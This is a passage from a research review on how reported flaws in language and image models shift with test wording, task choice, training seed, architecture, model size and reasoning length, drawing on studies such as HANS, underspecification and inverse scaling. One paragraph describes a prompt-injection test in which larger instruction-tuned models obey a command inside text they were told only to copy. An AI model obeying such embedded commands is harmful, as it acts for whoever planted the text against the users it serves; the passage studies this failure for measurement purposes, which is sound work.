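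Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they selected the questions to expose failures and that the scores don't describe everyday use. They point out that 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting questions. The questions therefore weren't chosen because those 16 models got them wrong, but Bowman's point about similar models still applies. All 18 models in the table come from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, as did the models that helped select the questions. GPT-6 is probably more likely to get a question wrong if GPT-5.5 did. A random sample of equally easy questions would almost certainly give higher scores.

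The pattern of failures is more informative than the scores. Among the 12 most consistent models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one of the four questions, whereas a model that lacked the skill should fail most of them. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed one particular question, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, while the other three questions together had 11.

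The flaw appears in models from several companies, but almost only on that variant of the task. A researcher who had tested only that variant would have wrongly reported a general flaw in spatial reasoning, and one who had tested only another variant would have missed the flaw almost entirely. A hidden ambiguity in a question could produce the same pattern, although this family of questions had passed a manual check.

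The study also supports Ball and colleagues' warning about human intuition. Kelly and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between people's and models' performance across 19 categories of question. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects in pictures was easy for people but was one of the models' weakest categories. The researchers wrote all these questions to trip up models, so the correlation might differ for ordinary questions.

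### Changing only the numbers

Rewording a question can accidentally make it harder. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, reduced this risk by changing only two small numbers. In their puzzle, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. They made four versions with numbers no higher than seven and asked a model each version at least 30 times.

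GPT-4 averaged 48%, but it solved one version almost every time and another almost never. Asking it to think carefully, or to give only the answer, changed the average, but its results still varied widely between versions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus varied in a similar way. Most other models of that generation got fewer than 40% right, and several never gave a correct answer.

The researchers then kept the family and the numbers but asked a different question, such as how many girls there are in total. That question has the same answer, M + 1, and requires the same addition. The swings mostly disappeared, and models that had failed the original puzzle did well. So the models could read the numbers, add them and count Alice as a girl. They had trouble only when they had to see the family from her brother's point of view, and only for some numbers.

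As with the Rs in "strawberry", a model can answer the published question correctly and still have the flaw. Nezhurina and colleagues published the puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month later and solved it nearly every time, even with Bob in place of Alice, but did badly on a new version with both characters. To test whether training on the puzzle could cause this pattern, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on examples of the original. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to almost perfect on most versions of the original puzzle but stayed poor on the new one. This doesn't prove that Claude's developers trained it on the puzzle, but a high score on the original can't rule that out.

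Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better but not always well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97% on MATH-500, a benchmark of advanced school mathematics, and 59% on a variant of the puzzle about friends, with large swings between versions. A smaller model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% and 0.3% on the same tests. Scores for OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied only slightly between versions and averaged above 70% on the harder puzzles. All of these models are now old, and the researchers say their puzzles lack variety. They also note that GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B did well when Mirzadeh and colleagues varied ordinary school maths problems in a similar way. The study therefore shows that an average score can hide a severe failure, but it doesn't show how many simple problems produce similar results.

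### Changing the task

Rankings of language models can depend on the choice of tasks, much as the rankings of survival-prediction methods depended on the choice of datasets. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Across the 70 possible ways to choose four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways. The models were mostly variants of the Transformer and many of their scores were probably close, so small and possibly random differences could have swapped some of the places.

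Rankings of image models also change with the task. Dehghani and colleagues ranked 32 image models on each of 19 visual tasks and compared each ranking with the overall one. The correlation averaged about 0.60 and was negative for some tasks, meaning that models that did well overall tended to do worse on them. Anyone claiming that one model is more prone to errors than another therefore needs to name the tasks.

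The effect of a given change in wording also depends on the task. Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *FLUKE*, made 17 kinds of small change to texts from existing benchmarks, with about 100 altered texts for each combination of change and task. People checked the altered texts and corrected the expected answer where the meaning had changed. Up to eight models then answered the original and the altered texts. The table gives the percentage of answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right, averaged over the models, for four of the six tasks:

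| Change | Finding names in a text | Working out whom a pronoun refers to | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a negation | 7.4 | 24.4 | 12.8 | 23.2 |
| Changing capital letters | 11.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 | 9.1 |
| Turning active verbs passive | 7.7 | 26.2 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Using names and things from other regions | 25.8 | 8.2 | 4.0 | 10.8 |
| Rewriting in Singaporean English | 8.5 | 15.8 | 3.0 | 12.8 |

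Switching verbs to the passive changed one in four answers on the pronoun task but hardly affected the maths task. Negation caused serious problems on three of the tasks, but when the models only had to find names, it did no more damage than most other changes. Capital letters, which are a clue that a word is a name, mattered more there. Someone who tested negation on only one task could have concluded either that it was a serious problem or that it was no worse than most other changes, depending on the task.

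The measure counts improvements as well as failures, so a high figure doesn't always mean lower accuracy. For example, names from other regions were usually easier for the models to find. A model that answers inconsistently would also score above zero even if the text stayed the same. This may partly explain the result for DeepSeek-R1, which changed at least 8% of its answers in the name-finding task under every kind of edit, even irrelevant ones.

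Improvements in models can also be limited to certain tasks. Otmakhova and colleagues found that the reasoning models GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were more consistent than three ordinary chatbots at maths but less consistent at finding names. In maths, 1.6% and 2.0% of the reasoning models' answers changed, against 2.7% to 5.5% for the chatbots. In finding names, 9.3% and 13.0% changed, against 6.4% to 7.5%. Kelly and colleagues found that the benefit of longer reasoning also depended on the task. Cutting Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low lowered its consistency by 42 points on maths and symbol tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones.

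These studies each change one or two things at a time. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) estimated how much several sources of variation contribute to the same set of scores. They ran 12 models 30 times on each of six benchmarks, which ranged from arithmetic puzzles to writing sonnets. They did the same with each of 10 reasoning strategies, all on one small model, such as asking for the answer directly or searching through many partial solutions. Then they divided the variance in the scores among benchmarks, systems (the models or strategies), individual questions and repeated runs.

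Identified factors accounted for 73.3% of the variance in the comparison of models and 75.2% in the comparison of strategies. Most of that came from the difficulty of individual questions and from interactions, in which a system does well on one benchmark or question and badly on another. The interactions would have been small if the systems had differed only in general ability. An average over all six benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to how a system will do on any one of them.

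Differences between whole runs accounted for only 0.6% of the variance for models and 1.2% for strategies. Repetition still matters, because individual answers can change while the total stays the same. For example, a model might get question 5 right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday, and do the reverse on question 9. Such changes are part of the unexplained variance, which was about a quarter of the total. Comparing total scores also doesn't always show which system is better. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the best strategy beat its closest rival in only 77% of paired runs.

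Potatmitis and colleagues also rewrote unclear prompts and repaired the programs that extract the answers. Average scores rose for every strategy, which fits Hua and colleagues' finding that rigid scoring misses correct answers. But the scores varied from run to run as much as before. They varied even when the model always picked the most probable next token, a setting that should give the same answer every time. Hua and colleagues used that setting to keep chance out of their comparison of templates, so some answers that changed between templates might have changed even if the template had stayed the same.

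## What changes when the same architecture is trained again

Training the same architecture twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed, produces two different networks. They usually score almost the same on the standard test, because training pushes both towards good answers on that kind of question. Training has much less influence on how they answer other kinds of question, so one network may fail far more often than the other on those.

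### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting parameters of a small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI's development set, which contains similar questions unseen in training, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions.

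The researchers then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset designed to catch shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its own words. In the examples below the first sentence doesn't imply the second, so a copy that always took the shortcut would score zero, and one that guessed would score 50%. The last three columns give the percentage of correct answers across the 100 copies:

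| Type | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4 | 41 | 76 |
| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9 | 33 | 67 |
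| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12 | 45 | 72 |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A researcher who had trained only one copy could have reported, accurately for that copy, either that BERT can't tell a subject from an object at all or that it usually can. But every copy failed on passives, and none did well on the other four types, where even the best scores were not far above chance. The copies differed mostly in how severe the flaw was, rather than in whether they had it.

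McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end in many different places that are equally good by its own measure. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this using the same 100 copies. Imagine a landscape in which each location is one possible setting of all the parameters and the altitude is the loss, which training reduces by moving the network downhill. To find out whether two copies, with parameters θ_A and θ_B, had ended up in the same valley, the researchers mixed their parameters in varying proportions,

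θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss L on MNLI questions as α went from 0 to 1. The height of any ridge between the copies is the largest value of

L(θ_α) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

The copies fell into two groups, with low ridges within each group and high ones between them. This was surprising because studies of image classifiers had mostly found a single valley. The smaller group relied on word overlap and largely ignored sentence structure. The larger group did better on the sentences in the table but was more prone to another shortcut, assuming that a sentence implies any complete clause within it. A model that takes this shortcut concludes from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

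Copies near the edge of one group behaved a little like those in the other, so the division isn't perfectly sharp. The groups also differed somewhat on the standard test, though all the accuracies were within 1.2 percentage points of each other. Longer training probably wouldn't have merged the groups. When Juneja and colleagues tracked models during fine-tuning on a second task, recognising duplicate questions, some models near the boundary moved to the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in.

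### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on new data from the same source as the training data. Developers normally choose models by that score, which doesn't distinguish between these models, so an arbitrary detail such as the random seed determines which one they get. This does no harm if the models also behave alike on other kinds of data, but they often don't.

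Their simplest example is an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day at the start and stays infectious for D days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people grows at a daily rate of

β − 1/D.

The early growth rate is 0.2 both with β = 0.3 and D = 10 and with β = 0.4 and D = 5, so early case counts can't distinguish between the two pairs. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 15% with the second. A program that fits the model to early data will find one pair or the other, depending on where its search starts.

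D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with flaws that help a model fit its training data. In one study of skin cancer, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a classifier learned to rely on the marks. The marks do help predict the diagnosis in such data, so every well-trained model should use them. Retraining can therefore give a clue to where a flaw comes from. If the flaw appears in only some runs, the data and architecture don't make it inevitable. If it appears in every run, the cause is probably something the runs share, such as the data, the architecture or a common pre-trained model. McCoy and colleagues' runs all started from one pre-trained BERT, so their experiment can't show whether the failure on passives is common to pre-trained BERT models or specific to that copy.

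To see how common underspecification is, D'Amour and colleagues retrained several kinds of model. One was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they trained 50 times with different random seeds. Accuracy on ordinary photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy varied much less on brightened photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

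Researchers pre-trained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task, producing 100 models for each task. One task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, but the models differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about jobs. The researchers measured this reliance as the correlation between each model's gender associations for jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier study of different types of pronoun system had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55, so changing the random seed made about as much difference as changing the type of system. More accurate models were about as biased as less accurate ones.

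The seed used in pre-training mattered too. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained copy tended to have similar levels of bias, so fine-tuning a single copy many times would have missed part of the variation. On StereoSet, a benchmark that tests for stereotypes in pre-trained models, the five copies' overall scores differed by up to 3.35 points. The top six models on the public leaderboard differed by less than that, even though they varied in size, architecture and training data.

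Choosing a lucky seed doesn't help much, because a model that did well on one of these special tests often did no better than average on another. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a result from a single model applies only to that model, not to its architecture or training method. Their evidence supports this for the sizes of flaws. The conclusion is too strict for cases like the passives, where 100 runs gave almost the same result, though nobody could have known that from the first run.

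### How much of the variation comes from the test set

Some of the difference between runs may come from which examples happen to be in the test. D'Amour and colleagues found that accuracy varied more across ten retrained skin-condition classifiers when they were tested on patients with the same skin type than when they were tested on all patients. For three of the four skin types they checked, the small number of test images could explain the extra variation.

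Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that runs differ on ordinary tests mostly because some are lucky with particular test pictures, not because they are better classifiers. He trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 percentage points. But when he divided the test set into two halves, the quarter of the runs that did best on the first half were on average only 0.02 points better than the other runs on the second.

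Jordan therefore separates two quantities. One is how much accuracy varies between runs on a given test set. The other is how much it would vary on an unlimited supply of similar questions, which he calls the underlying distribution. Let V be the variance in the error rate between runs on a test of n questions, and let vᵢ be the variance in whether a run gets question i wrong. If the errors on different questions were independent, V would equal the sum of the vᵢ divided by n². Only the excess reflects real differences in quality, and the estimate of the variance on the underlying distribution is

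n/(n − 1) × [V − (1/n²) Σ vᵢ].

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the standard deviation was 0.15 points on the test set but only 0.03 points on the underlying distribution.

He then fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

| Model | On the test set | On the underlying distribution |
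|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Most of the apparent variation between BERT-Base runs was luck. Picking the top 15% of runs on one set of questions would have gained only 0.09 points on another. For BERT-Large, almost all of the variation was real, because fine-tuning that model is unstable and some runs go badly wrong. Rerunning the training and keeping the best result is therefore worthwhile for BERT-Large but not for BERT-Base.

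These results are consistent with those of McCoy and colleagues, who also found little variation on ordinary questions. The variation they found on HANS is too large to be explained by luck with particular sentences. Even on a test of only 100 sentences, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and the standard deviation for swapped subjects and objects was 17. Jordan also found that real differences reappear when the test data differ from the training data. When he trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, the standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.034 points for ordinary photographs and 0.257 for sketches. He says the reason is unknown. People who look for flaws often use unusual questions, so stable scores on ordinary questions don't show that their results would be stable too.

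### Suites of repeated training runs

Few researchers can afford to pre-train a language model many times. Each of the 25 BERT copies that Sellam and colleagues released took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's specialised chips, and current chatbots cost far more to train. Sharing the copies lets others study the training procedure without paying to repeat it.

Sellam and colleagues used the 25 copies to test a treatment for gender bias. They measured bias much as D'Amour and colleagues did, using sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy stayed at about 62.6% across the copies, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. If a researcher measured 0.35 in one copy and 0.25 in a separately trained copy that had received the treatment, the difference could easily be due to the seed.

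A better design compares each copy with itself before and after a change. The researchers gave all 25 copies extra training on text in which they had randomly swapped male and female pronouns, and the average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. To check whether the drop was due to chance, they developed a method called the multi-bootstrap. A computer draws 25 seeds at random from the original 25, allowing repeats, and 60 occupations from the original 60 in the same way. It then calculates the average effect for this selection and repeats the process 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how much the answer depends on which seeds and occupations the researchers happened to have. The *p*-value was 0.001, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

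They also trained 25 new copies from scratch on the altered text, to see whether this worked better than a short course of extra training. The average correlation was lower, at 0.19. Whether this counts as an improvement depends on what the computer redraws:

| Redrawn at random | *p*-value |
|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Redrawing only the seeds would have shown a clear improvement, but it treats the 60 occupations as the only ones of interest, which is the mistake Coleman described with his lists of nouns and verbs. Redrawing only the occupations makes the same mistake about the training runs.

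A claim about one trained network is enough for someone who uses only that network, but developers need a claim about the training procedure because they want to know whether the next model they make will have the flaw. Researchers who make such a claim should specify which part of the procedure they repeated, since repeating only fine-tuning doesn't show how much the flaw depends on pre-training.

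*PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pre-training runs to Pythia, a family of openly available autoregressive language models, the type behind chatbots. This brings the total to ten seeds at each of five sizes. The paper finds that task scores, internal representations and the course of training are largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. That is encouraging for research on Pythia, but a particular flaw still needs its own check across the seeds, because the 100 BERT copies were also stable on their standard test.

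### Whether the internal cause recurs

Two separately trained copies of a network may fail on the same questions for different reasons, so a repair designed to change part of one copy might do nothing for the other.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the source of the differences among McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies. They took the ten copies that did best on the word-overlap sentences and the ten that did worst, and joined the early layers of one copy to the later layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group hardly reduced accuracy on MNLI, wherever the join was. Joining copies from different groups also worked if the join came early, but accuracy dropped markedly when the join came after about three quarters of the layers.

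The copies therefore seem to process sentences similarly at first and diverge towards the end. Copies with the same flaw also had interchangeable late layers, which suggests that the flaw has a similar internal basis in each. This evidence is indirect because Brown and colleagues tested the combined networks on ordinary questions, not on the ones that reveal the flaw. They also left out the 80 copies in between. The similarity of the early layers is not very surprising, since all the copies came from one pre-trained BERT.

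With separately pre-trained networks it is harder even to say what "the same cause" means. Trott proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one network might correspond to a mechanism in another, which he calls axes of correspondence:

- Functional: parts of both networks do the same job.
- Developmental: the parts appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in similar places, such as the third layer or the middle layers.
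- Relational: they interact with other parts in similar ways.
- Configurational: they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of the network's parameters or internal values.

He regards the functional axis as the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. The others describe how far the resemblance goes.

Trott tried out the developmental and positional axes on a very simple mechanism. An attention head determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it, and some heads concentrate on the token immediately before. He measured this "1-back attention" as the average share of a head's attention that goes to the preceding token. If A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j in a sentence of n tokens, the score is

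R = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1),

where i runs from 2 to n. He calculated it for every head in nine seeds of each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points during training.

In almost every run, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, when the model had processed roughly two billion tokens. The correlation between training curves averaged 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The position of the heads with the strongest 1-back attention was less consistent. In the smallest model, they formed in the third layer in some seeds and in the fourth in others, and there was even less agreement between sizes.

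The heads in this experiment are a normal part of a working language model, not a flaw, and Trott chose them partly because they were likely to appear everywhere. He measured where their attention went but didn't test what they contributed to the model's predictions. The causes of flaws may be less regular. If even such a basic mechanism can move between layers when only the seed changes, a researcher who has traced a flaw to one head can't expect to find its counterpart in the same place in another copy. It makes more sense to search the whole network for a part that does the same job, then switch it off and see whether the flaw disappears.

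## What changes with architecture, size and model generation

Retraining a model with a new seed changes only the seed, but a model from another company, or a later version from the same company, usually differs in architecture, size and training data at once. If it lacks a flaw that an earlier model had, any of these differences could be the reason. Research on image classifiers has come closest to separating their effects.

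### Texture and shape in image classifiers

For most of the 2010s, the standard design for recognising pictures was the convolutional neural network, or CNN. Its layers slide small filters across the image, so the early layers respond only to small patches and the later ones combine the results. Many researchers assumed that these networks recognised objects mainly by shape, as people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with 1,280 computer-made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. If S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture, then

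shape bias = S / (S + T).

People had a shape bias of 96%. The four CNNs ranged from 17% for VGG-16 to 43% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22%. The formula leaves out any answer that matches neither the shape nor the texture, such as "clock" for the cat.

This looked like a flaw of the architecture, but Geirhos and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50 on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the object. The shape bias of this network was 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested less drastic changes. Developers usually train on random cut-outs of each photograph, which may show an animal's fur but not its outline. Hermann and colleagues used central or larger cut-outs instead, and added blur, noise and altered colours. They also replaced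 the convolutions with attention. The table compares the shape bias of a ResNet-50 with and without each change, in per cent:

| Change | Part of the recipe | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention instead of convolution | architecture | 23.2 | 20.2 |
| Central instead of random cut-outs | training data | 19.5 | 28.4 |
| Larger cut-outs, blur, noise, altered colours and longer training | training data and length | 19.5 | 62.2 |
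| Repainted photographs | training data | 22 | 81 |

The first three rows come from Hermann and colleagues and the last from Geirhos and colleagues. Architecture had some effect. With the same random cut-outs, AlexNet had a shape bias of 28% and VGG-16 had one of 11%. The changes to the data mattered far more, but they also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 76.6% for the original network to 71.1% for the one with a shape bias of 62%. Texture is a useful clue in ImageNet, which contains many breeds of dog with similar shapes.

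Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to link any patch with any other. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) compared several of them with a ResNet pre-trained on the same datasets and found that the transformers had a higher shape bias. This suggests that architecture affects shape bias, although the transformers were also larger. The result doesn't contradict the first row of the table, because Hermann and colleagues used attention that linked only nearby parts of the image. The ResNet was closer to people than the transformers were on a finer measure, based on what a model mistakes each object for.

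Shape bias also varies widely among transformers. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) reports a shape bias of 29% for a very small transformer and 55% for a large one, compared with 26% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. However, it found no general relationship between shape bias and the number of parameters. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP, which trains a network to match pictures with captions, raised the shape bias of both convolutional networks and transformers and left only a marginal gap between them.

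*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports the highest shape bias, 87%, for a transformer trained on about four billion images. Both the network and its training set were unusually large, so we can't tell from this result alone which was responsible. Newer models don't always have a higher shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures. OpenAI's GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases among them, and using a larger language model made no consistent difference.

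One problem with the conflicting-pictures test is that its pictures have texture all over the background as well as on the object. When *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) gradually faded the background, every model's shape bias rose. Even an untrained ResNet-50 had a fairly strong shape bias, so a high score doesn't show that a network can recognise anything.

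Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Instead of setting two clues against each other, Burgert and colleagues removed one at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut the picture into a grid of 36 pieces and shuffled them, which destroys the shapes of an object's parts. The table gives the percentage of its normal accuracy that each model kept:

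| | Texture smoothed | Pieces shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 | 76 |
| ResNet-50, older training methods | 80 | 28 |
| ResNet-50, newer training methods | 87 | 62 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89 | 24 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 93 | 65 |
| ViT (transformer) | 92 | 64 |
| ViT trained with CLIP | 95 | 76 |

By this test, the older ResNet-50 depended mostly on the shapes of small parts and much less on texture. The same architecture with newer training methods did about as well as the transformer. However, some of the newer methods blank out parts of the training pictures, so models may have already been trained on similar damage. The results for EfficientNet also suggest that better training doesn't remove the weakness from every architecture. The weakness depends on the subject matter too. ResNet-50 networks trained on satellite images relied heavily on texture, and those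 trained on medical images relied more on colour.

So the strong texture bias of 2018 was not an inevitable result of using convolutions. Another difference from human vision did persist across architectures, as most models failed on the same pictures as each other and not on the ones that people found hard. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found this when they tested 52 models and 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and silhouettes. The best models nevertheless matched or beat people, who saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, and larger training sets helped more than newer architectures.

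Two models that are each right 95% of the time will both be right on about 90% of the pictures even if their errors are unrelated, so the researchers counted only agreement beyond chance. On sketches, most of the CNNs and transformers agreed closely with each other and much less with people, though a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images made more human-like mistakes. Two networks with the same architecture but very different training pictures agreed less than two networks with different architectures trained on the same pictures. Changing the architecture but not the training data is therefore a weak test of whether a flaw is general.

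### Larger models

Larger models usually do better, but on some tasks they do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a contest to find such tasks, described in *Inverse Scaling*. They measured a model's size by the amount of computation used to train it. They received 99 entries and gave prizes to 11. Contestants could test their tasks on GPT-3, and the organisers then ran them on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a quirk of GPT-3 would not be enough to win. People agreed with the expected answers at least 98% of the time.

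One winning task, Memo Trap, asks for a quotation that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends with "heavy". Larger models are more likely to choose the familiar ending, "fonder". Another task inserts "not" into ordinary questions, such as whether a beagle is not a type of dog or not a type of pigeon. Small models guess, while larger ones tend to wrongly pick "dog". For most of the winning tasks, performance declined with size in most of the model families, which is good evidence that the decline wasn't specific to one developer's data. Because contestants searched for these tasks, the contest doesn't show how common they are.

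*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) then ran the 11 tasks on PaLM, a Google model family whose largest member used about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four, and rose throughout on one. The paper speculates, without testing the idea, that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. In the beagle question, the easier task is to say what a beagle is. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the easier task and so give the wrong answer, and the largest do the real one.

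The researchers also warn that an upturn doesn't mean a task is solved, since the largest model often scored no better than the smallest. PaLM came in only four sizes, so an upturn could depend on a single model. The pattern also depended on the prompt. When the researchers added one solved example, none of the four declining tasks still showed a steady decline.

Results for GPT-4, which McKenzie and colleagues obtained for five of the tasks, show how poorly one family's curve predicts another model's score:

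| Task | PaLM as size increases | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Memo Trap | falls, then rises slightly | worse than chance and worse than every GPT-3 model |
| Modus Tollens | falls, then rises | almost perfect |
| Into the Unknown | keeps falling | does well |

Modus Tollens tests whether a model can reason from "if John has a pet, he has a dog" and "John doesn't have a dog" to "John doesn't have a pet". Into the Unknown tests whether it can identify which of two facts would help to explain a story. The PaLM results suggested that the flaw would persist on Into the Unknown and fade on Memo Trap, but the opposite happened with GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4's size, and its training data also differed, so size may not explain its improvement on Modus Tollens and Into the Unknown. The correct answer in Modus Tollens is always "yes", so the smallest models could score nearly 100% just by favouring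 that word.

Some flaws appear only once a model is capable enough. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, a model must copy a sentence that contains a command without obeying that command. The smallest models couldn't copy the sentence. Somewhat larger ones could, but beyond about 10²¹ arithmetic operations of training, performance got worse again as models began to follow the command. The worst performers were in model families fine-tuned to follow instructions. Tests on small models alone would have missed this flaw.

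### Longer reasoning

Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks where longer reasoning makes answers worse. In one task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, includes up to five irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have (always two).

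With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distractions, while OpenAI's o3 changed little. When the distractions were computer code, Claude Opus 4 fell to about 80%, R1 stayed roughly level and o3 often improved. o3 had more trouble when the question resembled a famous paradox. On those questions, its accuracy rose with the number of distractions, perhaps because they made the paradox harder to recognise. Gema and colleagues report that longer reasoning harmed all the models on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. So the effect of irrelevant detail depended on the model family and the kind of detail, while trouble with long deductions was more common across models.

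Longer reasoning may not have caused the large fall in R1's score. Gema and colleagues first tested the effect of length by telling the model how much to reason. In a second test, they set no length, collected five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. R1's score fell sharply only in the second test, where a model might write more because its reasoning is already going wrong. Claude Opus 4's score fell in both, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning caused the fall.

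Longer reasoning did little harm on the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks, so a flaw that grows with a model's size doesn't necessarily grow with the length of its reasoning. It also didn't reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. The models tested date from 2025 and aren't current. In the 2026 study by Kelly and colleagues, longer reasoning made Gemini 4 Carbon much more consistent on maths and symbol questions, but those questions didn't test for this kind of distraction.

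### Newer models and old findings

Irrelevant sentences were already misleading language models in 2017, when Jia and Liang added them to the passages in SQuAD. Bowman compares the best system they tested with two later models. The scores are F1, which measures how far a model's answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Jia and Liang made two altered versions of the test:

| Test | ReasoNet (2017) | BERT (2018) | XLNet (2019) |
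|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD | 81 | 87 | 89 |
| Altered, version 1 | 39 | 64 | 69 |
| Altered, version 2 | 50 | 72 | 77 |

ReasoNet was trained only on SQuAD, whereas BERT and XLNet were first pre-trained on large amounts of text. Bowman points out that the later models halved the error rate on the altered passages, from 61 to 31 points on the first version. But their error rate on the original test also fell, from 19 points to 11. The altered passages roughly tripled the errors of both ReasoNet and XLNet. By that measure, XLNet was almost as easy to distract as ReasoNet.

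In an award-winning 2020 paper, Linzen cited the 2017 result to support the claim that current systems behave unpredictably on data unlike their training data. This is Bowman's main example of a paper using the result against later systems. Several other highly cited papers made similar statements but didn't identify the models Jia and Liang had tested. Bowman is right that a study of systems without pre-training couldn't support a claim about later ones, but the claim may still have been true. Linzen and other researchers also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT and found that they differed widely on unusual sentences, which is much better evidence for the claim, at least for BERT.

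BERT scored below chance on Winograd questions, while DeBERTa, which has a nearly identical architecture, scored 96%, so even a claim limited to "BERT-style models" could have been badly wrong. Reports of failure also go out of date faster than reports of success because, Bowman argues, developers try to reproduce earlier successes in the next generation of models and get rid of the failures.

### Release date as a confounder

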